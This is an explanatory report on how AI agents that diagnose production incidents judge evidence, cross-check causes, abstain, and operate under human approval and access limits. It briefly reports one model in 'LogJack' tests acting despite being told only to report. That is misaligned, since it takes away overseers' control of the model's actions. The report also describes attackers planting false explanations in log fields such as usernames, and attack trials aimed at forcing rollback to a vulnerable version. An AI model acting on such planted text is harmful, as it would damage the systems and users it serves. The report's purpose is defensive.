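| Evidence | Provenance check | Freshness rule | Error that could pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | It came from the checkout error metric | It covers the last few minutes | An attacker's failed requests raised the count |
| Topology record | The inventory or trace collection it came from, and which services that covered | Check it again after any change to payments | Nobody ever recorded a dependency |
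| Traces | They came from checkout and payments, with a known sampling rule | They date from after 14:05 | A slow clock distorts the order of calls |
| Payments log | It came from payments, and outsiders can fill the username field | The store received a line from payments within the last minute | The username contains a false explanation |
| Database metrics | They came from the database payments uses now | They are less than a minute old | An update changed the unit |
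| Change record | The deployment tool wrote it, and nobody has altered it | It is complete up to the time of the search | An engineer made a change by hand |
| Runbook | A named engineer wrote it and another approved it | Withhold it if the database has changed since the last test | The reviewer approved a wrong diagnosis |

A runbook from before a database migration would pass a provenance check, because an engineer on the team wrote it in good faith and nobody has tampered with it. But the database it describes is no longer in use, so a change-based freshness rule would reject it.

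Suppose the agent's query for database load goes to a test database by mistake. The reading is five seconds old, so it passes the freshness rule, but the provenance check rejects it because it came from the wrong source. A forged change record with a current timestamp would also pass the freshness rule, but a check of who wrote it would catch the forgery.

An agent with only a provenance check would accept the old runbook, and an agent with only a freshness rule would accept the wrong database and the forged record. Using both would catch all of these errors, as long as the agent's software rejects evidence that fails either check. If it combined the results into a single score, a strong result on one check could offset a failure on the other.

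### When genuine, recent evidence is false

If an attacker puts a false explanation in a username, the payments log record containing it passes a check of its source and hash, because the payments service did write the line. The record also passes any reasonable freshness rule, because the failed payment happened seconds ago. To catch the false explanation, the provenance check has to work on individual fields and mark the username as chosen by an outsider, so that a filter can replace it.

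Corrupted telemetry can pass even a check of individual fields. For example, if an update changes the unit of query times, a reading still comes from the right database, is current and contains nothing written by an outsider. Recording the software version, as Zhao and colleagues recommend, would help only if somebody had also recorded that this version used a different unit.

Some systems not only reject old evidence but also prefer the newest. This is risky because it favors anyone who can add records during an incident. Suppose the agent finds a runbook that engineers tested last month, a change record from 14:02, and a username logged at 14:06 that contains a claim that the database is at fault. A rule that ranks them by date puts the username first. An attacker who sends one failed payment every ten seconds will always have a record less than ten seconds old, while the team adds to its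 change record only when it changes something.

Ranking evidence by date would be a poor rule even without an attacker, because evidence of a cause is often older than evidence of its effects. In the checkout incident, the line showing the true cause dates from 14:02, and thousands of newer lines describe only the errors that followed.

A safer rule is to compare dates only between versions of the same record from the same controlled source. A reviewed runbook page can then replace its previous version, but a username can't take precedence over the change record just by being newer. An attacker who can edit the runbook could still exploit this rule by creating a new version, so the agent's software should also check that an authorised person approved the edit.

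If the agent ranked evidence by how official it is, an approved runbook would outrank a live reading from the database, and the agent would blame a stalled database even while the readings showed normal query times. Provenance and freshness are better used to decide which evidence the agent may consider than which explanation is true. When genuine, current records disagree, the agent needs confirmation from a source that the same attacker or fault could not have affected.

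## Cross-checking, declining to answer and limits on action

Evidence that passes both checks can still be false, so an agent also needs to test its explanation against the live system. It chooses a measurement that should give one result if the explanation is true and a different result if it is false, then takes that measurement.

### Testing a suspected cause

In the checkout incident, the old runbook lists a stalled database as the cause, while the change record points to a smaller connection pool. Either fault would make the payments service time out waiting for a connection, so the agent would need to check the number of open connections rather than look for more timeouts. If the database had stalled with the pool at its old size, the service would use all 100 connections, but after the 14:02 change it can open only 10. A count of 10 doesn't show that the database is healthy, so the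 agent would also check query times.

Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes an incident from the team that runs Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. An alarm suggested that one model had run out of capacity everywhere, which should have caused errors across all the groups of servers running it. The agent matched each error to its routing record and found that 96.5% came from two groups. It then suspected uneven quotas, and checking these exposed a bug in another system.

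Palcuie describes a case where Claude repeatedly failed to run this kind of test. When a particular cache fails at Anthropic, requests and errors rise together, and Claude blames a lack of capacity. He has corrected it six or seven times. The rise in requests fits both explanations, so only a reading from the cache itself could show which is correct. Palcuie says a written correction helps with this pattern but not with the many others where Claude confuses correlation with cause.

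Some designs require the agent to look for counter-evidence. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), which covers software faults in autonomous heavy vehicles, requires each hypothesis to be a single falsifiable statement with predictions. The agent must also list counter-evidence or state that it found none. This requirement is sensible because agents tend to stop at the first explanation that fits, but an agent can write "none found" after a poor search.

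An agent can also rule out a cause too quickly. Gopal and Krishnan describe a run in which the agent dismissed a candidate in one line because its anomaly began later, although the telemetry it had received contained the relevant signal. An agent needs a supporting reading to rule out a cause, just as it does to confirm one.

Undoing a suspected change is another way to test a diagnosis. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes an evening when about 44 tests had stopped running. Claude traced this to a setting that somebody had switched on that morning. A colleague switched it off, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal. Palcuie also recommends rolling back a suspected change if that is easy, then checking whether the errors fall.

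But a rollback can do harm. *AI in SRE*, a paper on Google's practices by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, warns that it may remove security patches released after the suspected change. In the AIOps attack trials, one of the attacker's goals was a rollback to a vulnerable version. So before rolling back, the agent needs some reason to suspect the change besides text that an outsider could have written.

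### Whether two sources are independent

Two sources are independent if an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. If each is wrong 10% of the time, two independent sources are wrong together 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If one collector feeds both and causes nearly all their errors, they are wrong together close to 10% of the time.

Most pairs of sources fall somewhere in between. Let c be the probability that the shared collector makes both sources wrong, and r the probability that a source is wrong by itself when the collector works. The probability that both are wrong is then:

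c + (1 − c)r²

In the table, each source's total error rate stays at 10%, and only the part that comes from the collector changes. The last column is for readings with two possible values, such as "healthy" and "faulty".

| Chance that the collector makes both wrong | Chance that both are wrong | Chance that they are wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
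| 10% | 10% | 10% |

A collector fault that occurs 1% of the time nearly doubles the chance that both sources are wrong. In the bottom row, the second source adds nothing.

In the checkout incident, the payments log and the traces may pass through the same collector. Querying the database directly for its number of open connections would avoid that collector, and so would checking customer complaints. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, Google's Detectr system groups complaints from social media, support requests and forums to find outages that ordinary monitoring misses.

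Customer complaints are independent of a broken collector but not of an attacker, who can post complaints as well as send failed requests.

### Asking a second model

Two models that read the same log share one source of evidence, so if an attacker planted a false explanation in the log, both receive it. The second model can catch errors in the first model's reasoning, but less often than one would expect from the number of models.

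Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten models that judge other systems' outputs and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the judges' errors. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Here it gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, which matches the paper's estimate.

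Choosing models from different companies helps only partly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Neither paper tested incident diagnosis, so the exact figures may not apply to it.

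The vehicle-fault system's analysts work in separate sessions and use different methods, and the system counts agreement between them as corroboration. Somarouthu's team takes a more cautious approach, putting ambiguous questions to models from three providers and gathering more evidence when they disagree. This is a better use of several models, because they may agree by making the same mistake, whereas disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong.

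### When the evidence does not settle the cause

An agent should report that the cause is unsettled if two explanations fit all the readings and it can't take the reading that would distinguish them. Riddell and colleagues have a checklist for identifying evidence that is too weak to support a claim. It covers timing, frequency, mechanism, provenance, specificity and whether the evidence distinguishes between causes. By itself, the change record in the checkout incident passes the timing check but doesn't distinguish between causes.

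*ARGUS* (Senja, Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes a read-only diagnosing agent for Kubernetes with some of these rules built in. The agent's instructions require it to cite evidence for every claim and write "Unknown" where it has none. Ordinary code rejects a report that lacks the minimum evidence for that type of alert. For a program that keeps crashing, the minimum is its current state and its logs.

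This check tests whether the agent collected the evidence, not whether the evidence is true, so a log with a planted explanation would count as evidence. The agent can stop without passing the check, for example when it runs out of tool calls, but its report then gives the reason. ARGUS named the right cause in all ten test incidents, which is encouraging but doesn't show how it behaves when the data are insufficient to identify the cause. Zhu and Pu found that instructions to abstain are unreliable by themselves.

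Declining to answer can prolong an outage. In the checkout incident, 27 payments fail every second, so 24,300 fail if an engineer needs 15 minutes to find the cause without the agent's answer. Suppose the agent proposes a repair that would end the failures at once if its diagnosis is right, but would add 6,000 failed payments to that total if it is wrong. Acting then causes fewer failures on average than waiting for the engineer if the diagnosis has more than about a 20% chance of being right.

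If a wrong repair instead stopped every payment for four hours, about 3.3 million payments would fail, and the diagnosis would need more than a 99% chance of being right to justify the repair. The same evidence can therefore be strong enough for a low-risk, reversible repair and far too weak for a dangerous one. Both calculations optimistically assume that a wrong answer doesn't slow the engineer's own search.

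An agent that declines to name one cause can still list the remaining explanations, the evidence for each, and the reading that would distinguish them. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, when Google's AI Operator can't find the cause of an incident, it hands the incident and the full history of its investigation to an engineer. Palcuie's team tells Claude to mark uncertain points in its incident reports for a person to resolve, and treats a report as unofficial until somebody has done so. Palcuie says Claude's judgement of its own uncertainty is useful but imperfect.

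### What operators let their agents do

Operators can reduce the harm from a wrong diagnosis by restricting what the agent can change. Somarouthu writes that the Kiro team's agent has read-only access to the company's cloud accounts, and that 96.9% of its tool calls only read data. Every claim it posts links to the query that produced it. In one incident, it ruled out the competing explanations and recommended a next step. The engineer on call decided whether to take it. The agent also drafts code fixes, which a person must review.

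Read-only access is safest when the agent's credentials enforce it, because at least one model in Shah's *LogJack* tests took action despite being told only to report.

Google's agent, AI Operator, has more freedom. It can carry out repairs by itself for minor incidents but needs an engineer's approval for critical operations. It can't run commands directly, so it sends each request to a separate control program, which makes a trial run, confirms that the request relates to an open incident and checks for conflicting actions. If the risk seems high, the program sends the request to an engineer. Engineers can also stop every agent's actions at once.

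These checks mainly test whether an action is safe, not whether the diagnosis behind it is right. A needless database failover could pass if an incident is open and the backup copy has enough capacity. The failover might do little damage, but the connection pool would still be too small.

Google and Anthropic differ on whether an agent may use a person's own permissions. Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google say that agents must not use their developers' standing credentials, because one mistaken prompt could bring down a service worldwide. Anthropic's setup kit for incident diagnosis is read-only, and its agent usually proposes fixes as code changes for a person to approve. But an Anthropic engineer has also given a separate agent his own permissions to release new features gradually. Google's rule is safer after a wrong diagnosis, because a separate account can have fewer permissions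 and its actions are easier to trace.

The companies report good results:

- Google says that giving engineers one likely cause, with steps to verify it, cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. It reports a cut of roughly 44% for incidents covered by a separate tool that assembles the evidence.
- Somarouthu reports a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds after one alarm.
- Anthropic's engineer reports a median of 14 minutes to the first analysis.

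All these figures are self-reported by companies that sell AI products. Google says it tested the 10% result by comparing incidents with and without the assistance, which is better evidence than a single example, but it doesn't say how many incidents it compared. The figures also measure speed and don't show how often the diagnosis was wrong, so a fast wrong answer would improve Anthropic's median as much as a fast correct one.

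Palcuie is much less confident, although he also works at Anthropic. He uses Claude to gather evidence before he opens his own dashboards, but says it can't replace the engineers on call.

### Whether human approval is enough

An engineer who approves each repair can spot bad evidence and refuse the repair if they have the time and information to judge independently. During an outage, the engineer may have only the agent's summary and be under pressure to restore service quickly. That summary may combine an attacker's false explanation with genuine details that the agent added. In Amazon's retail incident, the engineer was also a human check but acted on the AI tool's outdated advice.

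Slides from a 2026 USENIX conference for reliability engineers claim that human review doesn't work because people "rubber-stamp AI suggestions". This is a practitioner's opinion, but a randomised experiment described in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found a similar tendency. The 2,784 participants, who labelled data with AI help, were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when corrections took extra effort. Checking a diagnosis usually takes much more effort than approving it.

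Experts may be more careful about relying on automated advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence that people relied too heavily on such advice, and four without. All four studies without this evidence tested experts on tasks that matched their work. Three of the nine also tested experts this way, and they found much weaker evidence than the other six. This is a good reason not to apply results from paid volunteers directly to on-call engineers.

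On-call engineers differ in experience, and Palcuie says that new team members are immediately swayed by Claude's mistaken capacity explanation. Senja and colleagues interviewed six on-call engineers, who trusted the agent's diagnoses but doubted its proposed fixes. That doubt might prevent a harmful repair, but an engineer who trusts a wrong diagnosis could still search for the wrong fault.

### Showing reviewers the raw evidence

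Supporters of human approval can reply that it works better when reviewers receive the raw evidence and its dates. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this most directly in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, where they asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject requests from an office agent. In one example, the agent asked to send an approved auditor a file containing raw invoice data that the user had forbidden it to share.

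Each volunteer used one of four approval screens and made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

| What the screen contained | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's limits and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
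| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Showing reviewers more evidence reduced unsafe approvals. Arranging that evidence may have reduced them further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points had a 95% interval that included zero. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

The full log added about 22 seconds to a decision. In the checkout incident, about 600 payments would fail in that time, a tenth as many as a needless failover would add. Checking a real diagnosis would probably take longer.

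Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which parts of an AI's answer help people check facts. On sentences where the AI was unsure but its verdict was correct, people shown only its search results and quoted evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, the evidence did not measurably reduce their accuracy. Also showing the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than having no help when it was wrong.

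In a later round, after people had gained practice, the evidence no longer helped significantly, and the full answer with the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Experienced engineers might likewise gain little from an agent's evidence and become less accurate if they read its conclusion first, though the study did not test engineers.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) supports separating evidence from explanation. When the model was wrong, people answered 31.8% of questions correctly if it gave sources alone, 17.2% if it gave only an explanation, and 23.1% if it gave both. Sources also made people spend longer on the task.

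Listing alternatives may not be enough to protect people from a model's wrong answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people a model's two most likely answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right but did not rise significantly when it was wrong. *JustDiag!* (2026), which presents a diagnosis system showing its evidence, alternatives and uncertainty, warns that too much trust could still spread wrong diagnoses.

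These experiments support giving reviewers the evidence before the agent's conclusion, but none of them studied on-call engineers during an outage, used planted telemetry or measured the effect of displaying dates. The case for showing dates rests on examples like the old payments runbook. An engineer who can see that the runbook was last tested before the database migration has a clear reason to reject the failover. Raw evidence can mislead people too, so the screen needs to mark any text that an outsider could have written.

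### Keeping engineers able to judge

A reviewer also needs to know the system well enough to recognise a wrong diagnosis. Kalache (2026) argues in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* that engineers lose this knowledge when agents handle the routine incidents they used to learn from. He cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on automation, which argued that operators need more training once machines do the routine work, because people still have to handle the unusual failures. Palcuie shares this worry and says he has not resolved it.

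Papapanagiotou and colleagues take almost the opposite view. They call it counterproductive to preserve manual skills that can't keep up with the growth of the systems, and want engineers to design the agents' limits instead. That may work for routine repairs, but Google's agent still hands people the incidents it can't diagnose, and they have to find the cause themselves.

Kalache recommends regular practice on simulated outages but gives no measurements of its effect. His employer, Rootly, has helped develop such simulations, so it has a commercial interest in the advice. A useful exercise for reviewers would include some incidents where a stale runbook or a planted log line leads the agent to a wrong diagnosis. The team could then measure how often its engineers reject wrong diagnoses and how often they reject correct ones.
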